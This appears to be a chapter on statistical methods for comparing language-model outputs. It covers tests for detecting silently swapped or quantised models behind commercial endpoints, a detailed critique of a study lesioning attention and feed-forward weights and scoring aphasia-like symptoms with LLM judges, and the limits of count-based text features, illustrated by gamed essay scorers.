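Roll and colleagues compared symptom profiles after damage to a model's attention components with those after damage to its feed-forward components, and the p-value depended on what they counted as a case. Counting each combination of model, layer and severity gave 360 pairs and a p-value of 0.0004. Averaging within each of the five models first gave 0.091, and averaging within each of the three model families gave 0.333, although the difference pointed the same way in every model and family. The values 0.091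 and 0.333 are the lowest that a sign-flip test can return for five and three cases if it counts the observed result as one extra assignment, as many programs do. The study therefore gives strong evidence about the five models it tested, but three families are too few for a significance test to support a claim about models in general.

### Random seeds and decoding

Even deterministic features vary from run to run when the text does. Most systems choose each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the temperature T:

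probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

Each z is the model's score for one possible token. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the token with the highest score.

As with LLM judges, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities of its first output token fluctuated throughout (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

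Random choices elsewhere in the experiment also add variation. A partial lesion sets a random subset of weights to zero, and a number called the *seed* determines which ones. Roll and colleagues found that changing only the seed could move the feature profile almost as far as changing which component they damaged. Running the same damaged model on more prompts wouldn't reveal this variation. The researcher has to repeat the damage with several seeds and treat each seed, not each output, as a new case.

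A direct way to measure all this variation is to compute the distance between two batches from the unchanged model, collected in the same way as for the real comparison. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly compares models with human writers by dividing each difference in style by the typical variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

### Testing each feature separately

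A significant distance doesn't show which features changed, so researchers usually also test each one. With a threshold of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Across 28 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If three features have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni requires a value below 0.017 and accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg also accepts the second, because 0.03 is below 0.033.

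Roll and colleagues applied the second method to 21 symptoms. Off-topic answers were 1.36 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 2.69. Because that interval excludes zero, the difference would have counted as a finding if off-topic answers had been the only symptom tested, but after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.15.

Testing the combined distance involves only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, provided the researcher chose the features beforehand. Trying several feature sets and reporting the one with the lowest p-value raises the false positive rate.

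### Comparing whole texts: Model Equality Testing

A test that uses features chosen in advance may miss changes elsewhere in the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the texts themselves instead. It addresses a problem for customers of the many companies that sell access to the same openly published models. A company can save money by quietly running a *quantised* version of a model, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Customers see only the text returned by the company's *endpoint*, the address that receives their requests.

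The test needs two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the endpoint. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

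Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two reference answers match at two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four comparisons between the samples give 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both samples came from the same model, the MMD would be zero on average, but unlike the profile distance it could be slightly negative, because the formula never compares an answer with itself. A permutation test, or repeated sampling from the trusted copy, then gives the p-value.

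The method still uses features implicitly. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to a model's choices from a fixed list of options, scoring two choices as 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The MMD then equals the squared Euclidean distance between two lists of proportions. Gao and colleagues' version similarly compares how often each token appears at each position, so one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word to a different position. The test would also miss a difference between two models that use the same tokens equally often at each position but combine them differently.

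Gao and colleagues tested the method on five models with known alterations, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the median *power*, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was a mild reduction in numerical precision. The test detected retraining on computer code even though the prompts had nothing to do with code.

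In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced text that differed from that of the published weights. To be cautious, they failed an endpoint only if its text differed from that of both the full-precision and the half-precision versions. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

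A median can hide cases where a test performs poorly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the same test to look for quantised versions of smaller models. The test's power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate.

### Newer tests for silent changes

Later methods are designed to detect smaller changes with fewer requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that its test has higher power than the MMD test against quantised models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the probabilities that some providers return with the text. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and runs a permutation test on the average log-probabilities.

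To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only slight changes. They report the AUC, the probability that a method scores a comparison between the original and an altered model higher than a comparison between two samples from the original. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. They then monitored 189 endpoints for a little over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

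*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone by using unusual prompts. At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model switches between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one token appears every time. B3IT finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ.

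With five of these prompts and three replies to each, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 in detecting altered versions of nine models, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at the same cost. Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a model twice its size.

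The most recent of these tests asks for simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have different favourites, so the proportions work like a fingerprint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such prompts and send each one 50 times. A script sorts the replies into categories, and a chi-squared test compares the counts for each prompt with stored counts from the official model. This produces five p-values, which they combine as follows:

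T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)], combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

A very small p-value becomes a very large number, while a p-value of 0.5 becomes zero, so one informative prompt is enough to make the combined p-value small. For example, if one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 current models, with one model presented as another. For the four models they examined in more detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per check.

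### What a significant result means

A significant result means that the two settings probably produce different distributions of text on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show why. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added an instruction, such as to answer in lower case, their test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of checks. An auditor who saw only the p-value might have wrongly concluded that the provider had swapped the model.

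A nonsignificant result is also hard to interpret unless the same procedure can detect a known change. In their main experiment, Zhou and Ackerman promised models that good work would lead to an outcome the models had ranked either high or low. After correction, no text feature differed significantly between the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. But the appeal to do well had clearly changed several of the same features, so the procedure could detect at least some effects.

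Significance also doesn't measure how large a change is, since a big enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. The distance is a better guide to size, but it doesn't show whether the text got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on programming problems. In one case, Perplexity's version of a Llama model returned incorrect code, while a heavily quantised version of the same model returned strings such as "simulation!!!!". The distance between their outputs was large, even though both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems.

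## The lesioned-model study: ten text features beside an LLM scorer

In May 2026, Roll and colleagues published a study testing whether damage to different parts of a model leads to different kinds of faulty text. They measured the same outputs with an LLM scorer and with ten surface features. Both methods found a difference, but mostly in different properties of the text.

### The lesions

The five models have about a billion weights each. They are Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Gemma 3 with that training. All five are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each position separately.

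The attention part has four tables of weights. Two of them, Query and Key, determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the other two, Value and Output, determine what information it takes from them. The feed-forward part has three tables, called Gate, Up and Down. A lesion damages one table in one layer:

damaged weight = original weight × m

Here m is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise, where s is the severity of the lesion (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). At 100%, the whole table is always zero.

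The four Llama and OLMo models have 16 layers each and Gemma has 26, for a total of 90 layers. With four severities, that makes 360 combinations of model, layer and severity. For each combination, the researchers paired the average of the three feed-forward lesions with the average of the four attention lesions, and they compared these pairs in their main test.

Every damaged model answered the same 20 prompts, always generating the most probable next token. The 112,426 scored outputs include repeated runs of the same prompt on the same damaged model. The researchers removed these duplicates and used the remaining 44,527 outputs in the main test.

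### The Text Aphasia Battery

Clinical tests of aphasia use speech, pictures and gestures, which a text-only model can't handle. Roll and colleagues worked with speech-language pathologists to adapt one short clinical test, the Quick Aphasia Battery, into a written test called the TAB. It has four subtests with five items each. Three of the subtests cover word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition, and a script can check their answers.

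In the fourth subtest, *connected text*, the model writes three to five sentences on a topic such as a first job or a happy childhood memory. These responses have no single correct answer, so Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each one for 19 symptoms. Its prompt gives a one-line definition and an example of each symptom. For instance, it defines "neologisms" as invented words, as in a wish to buy "a blorf". The prompt also includes two correctly labeled transcripts.

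Some symptoms differ only in interpretation. "The ball, the ball, the ball" is the example of a perseveration, while "Dammit, dammit, dammit" is an example of "stereotypies and automatisms", which are overlearned phrases that a speaker produces with ease. A repetition count does not distinguish them. It is also unclear what would make a phrase overlearned for a language model.

The lesion study changed the TAB procedure by applying the symptom list to all 20 prompts, including the 13 that call for a one-word answer, and by using 21 symptoms instead of 19. The longer list includes "target unclear" and "halting and effortful", which the original TAB omits as unsuitable for text. The TAB's validation therefore applies only partly to the lesion study.

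### Agreement with clinicians

For the validation, Roll and colleagues collected 561 texts, of which 306 were transcripts of people with aphasia from the AphasiaBank research database and 255 came from damaged versions of older models, including GPT-2. Five speech-language pathologists labelled the texts, and two or three of them labelled the same 82. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa on those 82 texts, calculated in three ways.

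| Average over symptoms | Between clinicians | Gemini and the clinicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by how often each symptom occurs | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Unweighted, without symptoms that never occur | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| Unweighted, all symptoms | 0.061 | 0.794 |

The high score of 0.794 mostly reflects symptoms that were absent from the texts. If no text shows a symptom and Gemini never marks it, the calculation gives Gemini a perfect 1 for that symptom, which raises its average. Kappa between the clinicians is undefined in that case, and the calculation can enter it as 0, which lowers their average.

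The table also allows a rough estimate of how many symptoms were empty. If a share m of the symptoms counted as 1 for Gemini and the rest averaged 0.381, then

0.794 = m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0.381

and m is about 0.67. The clinicians' column, where the empty symptoms count as 0, gives about 0.72. So around 13 of the 19 symptoms probably never occurred in the 82 texts, and the validation says almost nothing about how well Gemini recognises them.

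The researchers prefer the weighted average, which gives more weight to common symptoms and none to absent ones. They conclude that Gemini and the clinicians perform comparably. Both figures are low, which they attribute to the difficulty of identifying subtle symptoms without hearing the speaker.

The comparison also somewhat favours Gemini, because a majority vote is usually more reliable than one person's labels. A judge as good as a clinician should therefore agree with the majority more often than two clinicians agree with each other. Gemini's agreement with the majority was slightly lower, at 0.255 compared with 0.286 between clinicians. With only 82 texts, that difference could easily be chance, but the low agreement among clinicians makes their labels a weak standard for testing any scorer.

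### The scored result

Gemini marked at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Roll and colleagues compared the kinds of symptoms by computing the distance between the average profiles of 21 symptom rates for the two types of damage. The distance was 3.73 percentage points over the 360 pairs (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66, p = 0.0004) and 8.05 points for complete lesions alone.

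"Meaning unclear" accounts for more than half of this result. This symptom was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward damage, and 2.72² is 53% of 3.73². Off-topic answers had the next largest difference, followed by stereotypies (1.05), but only "meaning unclear" and "false starts" (0.98) differed significantly after correction for testing 21 symptoms.

The distance of 3.73 points is about as large as the typical change from one severity to the next, such as from 50% to 75%. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven tables into groups of three and four, the split between feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance. The second-largest distance, 3.27 points, came from grouping the attention table Output with the feed-forward tables.

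A single lesion's profile reveals little about which part of the model the researchers damaged. A classifier trained on some of the models and tested on another had a balanced accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result describes an average over many lesions.

Many of the lesions had hardly any effect, which probably keeps the average distance small. Damage to roughly the last 30% of a model's layers caused almost no symptoms. On the connected-text prompts, perseverations, stereotypies and off-topic answers occurred at an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in undamaged ones. The models without instruction training were already prone to these faults, and instruction training reduced total symptoms by 81%. The 3.73 points therefore measure the difference between two kinds of damage, and most of the symptoms in the outputs would have appeared without any damage.

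Feed-forward damage might also look different only because it is more severe. In Gemma, the Gate table has 27 times as many weights as the Key table, so lesioning it completely removes far more weights. The researchers tested this explanation by subtracting each condition's average symptom rate, which removes differences in the overall number of symptoms. The distance fell only to 3.21 points.

They also matched 96 feed-forward lesions with attention lesions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount. The profiles within a match were typically 28.3 points apart. Because this distance is between single lesions, random differences can inflate it. They don't report the distance between two attention lesions of equal strength, so it is hard to know how much of the 28.3 points comes from the type of component.

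### The comparison with people

The researchers also had Gemini score 6,000 AphasiaBank transcripts, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Anomia (difficulty finding words) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Perseverations | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The people were speaking and the models were answering short written prompts, so the tasks explain part of the difference. But when the researchers limited the comparison to human storytelling and the models' longer answers, the people still had more symptoms related to meaning and grammar, and the models still had more repetition and off-topic text.

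Earlier work had suggested a closer resemblance. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes lesions to the 2% of units most related to a particular type of aphasia. In one example, a model with lesions aimed at Broca's aphasia, which makes speech short and effortful, answered "How are you today?" with only a minimal affirmation. Random lesions of the same size left the replies mostly coherent.

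Roll and colleagues found some resemblance too. They compared symptom profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two profiles point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Key lesions scored 0.81 against anomic aphasia, in which people mainly have trouble finding words, but they also scored 0.70 against people with no aphasia, so the match is weak evidence of an aphasia-like fault. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* returns to this comparison with 14 text features, a text encoder and an LLM judge.

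### The same comparison without a scorer

Roll and colleagues computed ten deterministic features from the prompts and outputs to check whether the difference between components depends on the rubric. They ran the same paired test on the z-scored feature averages and found a distance of 0.295 standard deviations (95% interval 0.205 to 0.433, p < 0.0003).

It rose to 0.528 for severities of 75% and above, and to 0.741 for complete lesions. The scored distance grew by a similar factor from the full set to the complete lesions. For complete lesions, the features gave a lower p-value than the symptoms (0.002 against 0.018).

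The study names only the six features with the largest shifts. The last column of the table gives each one's contribution to the squared distance, calculated as its squared shift in standard deviations divided by 0.295².

| Feature | Feed-forward minus attention | In standard deviations | Share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetic character share | −1.46 points | −0.212 | 52% |
| Tiny-response rate | +0.93 points | +0.107 | 13% |
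| Prompt-content recall | −1.83 points | −0.102 | 12% |
| Prompt-bigram copy rate | +0.41 points | +0.084 | 8% |
| Unique-word ratio | −1.87 points | −0.076 | 7% |
| Repeated-token mass | +1.27 points | +0.045 | 2% |

These six features account for about 94% of the squared distance, and the other four account for the rest. The share of alphabetic characters alone accounts for about half of the squared distance. Without that feature, the distance would be about 0.205.

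The alphabetic share dominates because of the z-scoring. Its raw shift is smaller than those of recall and the unique-word ratio, but it typically varies by only about 7 points between conditions, compared with about 25 for the unique-word ratio (estimated by dividing the raw shifts by the standardised ones). Its drop of 1.46 points is therefore more unusual than the unique-word ratio's drop of 1.87. If we squared and added the six raw shifts instead, the alphabetic share would contribute only 18%.

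The Gate table is a likely source of the shift, since Gate lesions often reduced outputs to punctuation or a repeated function word. Even a few punctuation-only outputs would noticeably lower the average alphabetic share. The study doesn't report the feature distance with these outputs removed, though for the symptoms, excluding outputs with fewer than ten characters or two words left the scored distance at 3.99 points.

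The two kinds of damage differ in both the text features and the rubric scores, but the largest differences in each have little in common. More than half of the squared distance in rubric scores comes from unclear meaning, while about half of the squared distance in text features comes from missing letters. The feature result is still useful evidence that the two kinds of damage differ, because a quirk of Gemini's couldn't have produced it, but it doesn't confirm that meaning is less clear after feed-forward damage.

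### Random masks

The main study used only one random selection of weights, or mask, for each partial lesion. To see how much the choice of mask matters, the researchers damaged the Key, Gate, Up and Down tables in four layers of Gemma at 75% severity, with five random seeds each, and computed the features for the resulting 1,600 outputs.

With the same seed, a Key lesion and a feed-forward lesion were 2.51 standard deviations apart on average, while two lesions of the same component with different seeds were 2.42 apart. For any one lesion at this severity, the features can hardly separate the effect of the component from the effect of the mask.

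Both distances are much larger than 0.295 because the seed check averages distances between single lesions. The main test averages the differences over 360 pairs before computing a distance, which cancels most of the random variation. For example, if a feature rises by 2 in one pair and falls by 2 in another, the average distance is 2, but the distance after averaging the differences is 0. The main result can therefore hold even though individual lesions are so noisy. The complete lesions also support it because they have no random mask and gave the largest distance.

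A second LLM scorer, Gemma 4 E2B, rated 480 outputs from a similar check. Its symptom rates differed by 17.3 points between Key and feed-forward lesions and by 13.5 points between seeds. The ratio is 1.27, compared with 1.04 for the features, so the rubric seems to separate the components somewhat better. But the researchers ran this check only in two layers where they had already seen a difference between components, which gave the rubric an advantage.

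The features were also sensitive to a very small change in the lesion. In one check, the researchers replaced the removed weights with the table's average value instead of zero. The replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, yet the features moved by an average of 1.37 standard deviations. By comparison, Key and feed-forward lesions were 1.16 standard deviations apart, although the study may have averaged the two figures differently. The direction of the difference between components stayed much the same, with a cosine of 0.81. A tiny change to a model can change one early word, and therefore the rest of the answer, so individual outputs change more easily than the overall pattern.

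### How much of the symptom difference the counts explain

A scorer that marks symptoms whenever text is short or repetitive would provide little information beyond a word count. To test for this, Roll and colleagues used regression to predict each symptom's rate in a condition from simple features of the text in that condition. They then subtracted the predicted part of each rate and recalculated the distance between feed-forward and attention damage.

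| Features removed by regression | Distance between symptom profiles | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 points | 0.0004 |
| Word count | 4.09 points | 0.0004 |
| Word count and lexical diversity | 2.52 points | 0.015 |
| Word count, lexical diversity and repeated-token mass | 2.10 points | 0.044 |

Removing the effect of length increased the distance, so differences in length had been hiding part of it. Removing diversity and repetition as well reduced the distance to 2.10 points, from 3.73 originally. The squared distance is then less than a third of its original value, and the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The symptom scores seem to contain information that these three counts lack, but less than the original distance suggests.

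Using regression to remove the effects of length and diversity changed the results for individual symptoms more than the total. Perseverations went from 0.86 points more common after feed-forward damage to 1.74 points less common. The excess of "meaning unclear" shrank from 2.72 points to 1.13, so more than half of it went along with shorter or less varied text. The regression can't show whether repetitive text really was harder to understand or Gemini tended to call it unclear.

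It also left out the alphabetic share, the feature that differed most. The researchers partly covered this gap in another check by matching each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion whose outputs were closest in word count, lexical diversity and alphabetic share. The symptom profiles were still 4.09 points apart, but the matches were loose, so differences in these features could account for part of that distance.

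### Other scorers

As a check on the Gemini scorer, Gemma 4 E2B rescored 300 outputs for ten of the symptoms. The two models gave the same label 93.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.455, which implies that they would have agreed on about 88% of the labels by chance, since most labels are "absent".

Roll and colleagues then compared Key lesions with feed-forward lesions in a balanced sample of 18 combinations of model, severity and depth. The symptom profiles for the two lesion types were 9.16 points apart when scored by Gemini and 9.86 when scored by Gemma. These distances are similar, but the cosine between the two differences was −0.38. Gemma tended to score symptoms as less common after feed-forward lesions where Gemini scored them as more common.

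The scorers can agree closely on labels and still reach opposite conclusions because the differences between components are small. A distance of 9.16 points over ten symptoms is a typical difference of about 3 points per symptom. The scorers disagreed on 6.4% of labels, about twice that difference. If those disagreements fall unevenly between the two kinds of damage, they can reverse the result for several symptoms.

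The researchers interpret the two distances as support for a coarse difference between components. That support is weak because noise alone produces a positive distance, and with only 18 combinations there is a lot of noise. If both scorers had detected the same real difference, the cosine should have been clearly positive.

A Qwen model agreed with Gemini less closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.026 over 500 outputs, which is close to chance. The table compares both models with Gemini on the four symptoms for which the study reports results.

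| Symptom | Gemma 4: kappa with Gemini | Qwen: kappa with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 0.069 | 0.365 |
| Off-topic | 0.276 | −0.031 |
| Perseverations | 0.658 | 0.215 |
| Short and simplified utterances | 0.201 | −0.024 |

Gemma agreed with Gemini fairly well on perseverations, which are obvious in the text, but hardly more than expected by chance on "meaning unclear", the symptom that accounted for more than half of the squared scored distance.

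Gemma 4 E2B, rather than Gemini, may be the less accurate scorer. It is a small model that the researchers ran on a laptop, and a weak judge may disagree with a good one because it makes more mistakes. In the validation data, the kappa for "meaning unclear" was 0.467, among the higher values, but those labels came from other models and from people. Settling which scorer is right would require clinicians' labels for this study's own outputs.

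The study also repeated the main test using only the more reliable symptoms. Keeping the 12 symptoms with a kappa above 0.30 in the validation, including "meaning unclear", left the distance almost unchanged at 3.50 points. A stricter filter kept the 11 symptoms with values above 0.65 on AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less affected by rare symptoms. This filter removed "meaning unclear" and "off-topic", and the distance fell to 1.54 points (p = 0.052).

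Roll and colleagues therefore treat Gemini as a fixed instrument and base their main claim on the whole profile. They use individual symptom names to describe text, without claiming that another scorer would find the same symptoms. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the scored result less specific than its clinical vocabulary suggests.

### Outputs with no words to score

In one experiment, the counts worked better than the rubric. The researchers completely removed either the Key or the Gate tables from the first 13 layers of Gemma. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero.

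| Lesion | Average length | Unique-word ratio | Perseverations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Key tables | 2.9 | 0.16 | 5% |
| Random weights, same number as Key | 27.3 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Gate tables | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Random weights, same number as Gate | 36.3 | 0.50 | 1.7% |

Without its Gate tables, the model wrote only punctuation. The first two columns clearly show this collapse, and show no comparable one when random weights were removed. A single one-word output would have a unique-word ratio of 1, so the 0.05 probably comes from pooling 20 identical outputs, which gives 1/20.

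The perseveration rate, by contrast, is zero for both the undamaged model and the one that had stopped producing words. Other symptoms don't help much. In a related run scored by one of the local models, 90% of outputs had at least one symptom after the Gate lesion, compared with 97% after the random lesion, even though the randomly damaged model still wrote answers of about normal length. Gemma 4 found symptoms in 20% of outputs from both the undamaged model and the one without Key tables, whose answers were about a tenth as long.

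The TAB's symptoms describe faults in language, so they don't fit an output that has no words. The closest symptom is "short and simplified utterances", but its example, "I go store. I buy carrot.", still conveys a message. Roll and colleagues write that the rubric summarises the punctuation-only outputs poorly and that length and diversity describe them more faithfully. Adding a label for "no usable answer" would fix this problem, but somebody has to notice the failure before adding the label, and a word count is an easy way to detect it.

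### What the features leave undecided

The study's example outputs also include a case where the counts aren't much use. The table gives three features for excerpts from four answers to the prompt about the boy pushing the girl. As before, recall uses only the content words "boy", "pushing" and "girl".

| Model | Answer | Main symptoms | Unique-word ratio | Repeated-token mass | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
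| Undamaged | The girl looks down and holds a toy in a tense scene (paraphrased) | None | 0.84 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Key lesion | "The boy is pushing the girl." (four times) | Perseverations | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gate lesion | "the." (eight times) | Stereotypies, short utterances | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Up lesion | "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." (part of the answer) | Meaning unclear | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

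The counts easily pick out the second and third answers. The fourth has a fairly normal profile, and its recall is twice that of the undamaged model's answer. It has 20 words and ends with "They are doing the thing now." Replacing "thing" with "kite" and "doing" with "flying" makes most of the answer clear (the boy has a kite, and they are flying the kite now), but all three values stay the same.

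Before an LLM scores the text, Roll and colleagues use the ten features only to test whether attention and feed-forward lesions change it in different ways. They write that the features "cannot adjudicate meaning loss or clinical-style symptoms".

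## Why counts miss loss of meaning, and when they still track it

Roll and colleagues' caveat would apply to any list of counts, not only to their ten. Suppose a script turns each text x into a list of feature values F(x), and a further rule g turns that list into a verdict, such as "meaning lost". Two texts with the same feature values then always get the same verdict:

if F(x) = F(y), then g(F(x)) = g(F(y))

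Whether the rule g is a simple cut-off or a neural network trained on a million labelled examples, it receives the same numbers for both texts. If one text makes sense and the other doesn't, g is wrong about one of them.

Such pairs are easy to make by rearranging nouns. The grass text, "The boy pushes the girl and she falls on the grass", becomes "The grass pushes the boy and she falls on the girl", which is grammatical but absurd. The table compares both with a paraphrase of the original, "The boy gives the girl a push, and the push sends the girl down onto the grass".

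| Feature | Original | Nouns moved | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| Distinct words | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Unique-word ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Repeated-token mass | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Distinct word pairs divided by all word pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Letters divided by all characters except spaces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Entropy, in bits | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.17 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
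| Share of word pairs that also occur in the original | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The absurd sentence matches the original in every row but the last. MATTR and n-gram diversity are also identical for the two sentences, so adding them wouldn't help. The sequence of word classes is the same too, because each noun has replaced another noun. The 11 words can be arranged in 6,652,800 different orders, nearly all of them gibberish, and every order has the same length, unique-word ratio, repeated-token mass and entropy.

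The paraphrase produces the opposite error, because it keeps the meaning but changes every value in the table. A distance based on the first eight rows would be zero for the sentence that lost its meaning and well above zero for the paraphrase.

The same argument applies to whole conditions. If a lesion made a model swap the nouns in every answer, the feature profile would not change. A permutation test would give a significant result no more often than if the model were unaltered, however many outputs the researchers collected.

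Counts miss the swap because they discard the information needed to detect it, but some other fixed computations keep that information. A script that compares the full text with the only correct answer would reject the swapped sentence. Programs that use embeddings or test whether one sentence follows from another may also detect the swap, because they use more than counts.

### Negations, numbers and the wrong question

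The measure in the last row of the table depends on word order, and it does detect the swap, because two of the ten word pairs, "grass pushes" and "boy and", don't occur in the original. That is enough to show a mistake if the task was to repeat the sentence, but it isn't much use if the task allowed rewording, because any cut-off that rejects the absurd sentence at 0.80 also rejects the paraphrase at 0.25.

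Other small edits cause the same problem. Changing "The boy often pushes the girl" to "The boy never pushes the girl" reverses the meaning, but "often" and "never" both have five letters, so none of the output-only values change. The edit breaks two of the five word pairs, but so does replacing "often" with "frequently", which barely changes the meaning. A script could count words like "not" and "never" instead, but it would then flag "The boy never stops pushing the girl", which isn't a denial.

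Swapping two numbers can make an instruction dangerous without changing which words it contains. "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours" allows six tablets a day, and "Take 8 tablets every 2 hours" allows 96. If the prompt contains the first instruction and the model returns the second, prompt-content recall is still 1.00. The copy rate drops to 0.20, since only the word pair "tablets every" survives, but it drops even further, to zero, for the correct rewording "Take two tablets three times a day". A special-purpose check could extract each number with the unit that follows it, which would work as long as the model kept to that format. LLM judges aren't a complete answer either, since Siro and colleagues found them much worse at judging facts than fluency.

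Recall, the share of the question's content words that reappear in the answer, can detect some fluent answers to the wrong question. Suppose a user asks, "Can dogs catch colds from people?" If the model explains how to bake bread, recall is zero. But the reasonable reply "No, those viruses rarely jump between species" also scores zero. If the model explains whether people can catch colds from dogs, all four content words reappear and recall is 1.00. Recall can detect a change of vocabulary, which often accompanies a change of topic, but it can't distinguish two questions that use the same words.

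### Essay scoring and the nonsense generator

Researchers in education have argued about this problem for sixty years. In 1966, Ellis Page, who was developing a program to grade school essays, distinguished the qualities a grader cares about, which he called *trins* (for intrinsic variables), from the features a computer can count, which he called *proxes* (for approximations). For example, aptness of word choice is a trin, and the share of words that aren't on a list of common words is a prox for it.

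Page describes the first results in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and a program computed 30 proxes for each essay. Variation in word length and average word length best predicted the teachers' judgments, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.51. The number of commas had a correlation of 0.34, and essay length 0.32. A weighted sum of all 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' judgments, which accounts for about half of their variation.

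Using 30 predictors could have inflated that fit, so Page set the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade another 138. He then correlated the grades from four teachers and the computer with one another. The ten pairwise correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he challenged readers to identify which set of grades came from the computer.

The program had no access to what the essays argued. Page acknowledged that it "largely ignored order and sequence", so shuffling the words within each sentence would not have changed the grade much. Even so, the same 30 counts predicted teachers' ratings of ideas (0.72) about as well as their ratings of mechanics (0.69), probably because students with good ideas also tend to know longer words and write more. The halo effect may also have made the teachers' ratings of different qualities more alike.

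Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares such counts to a house full of books, which suggests that the owner reads a lot, though anyone can buy books by the foot. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates tested this idea on commercial essay scorers using BABEL, a program they wrote that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

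That essay received a 6, the top score, from e-rater. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses e-rater to score essays in the GRE, its graduate admissions test. Of 38 BABEL essays that Perelman submitted to the practice version of the test, 16 received a 6, and none scored below 4. All but two of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. To reach that length, he generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random.

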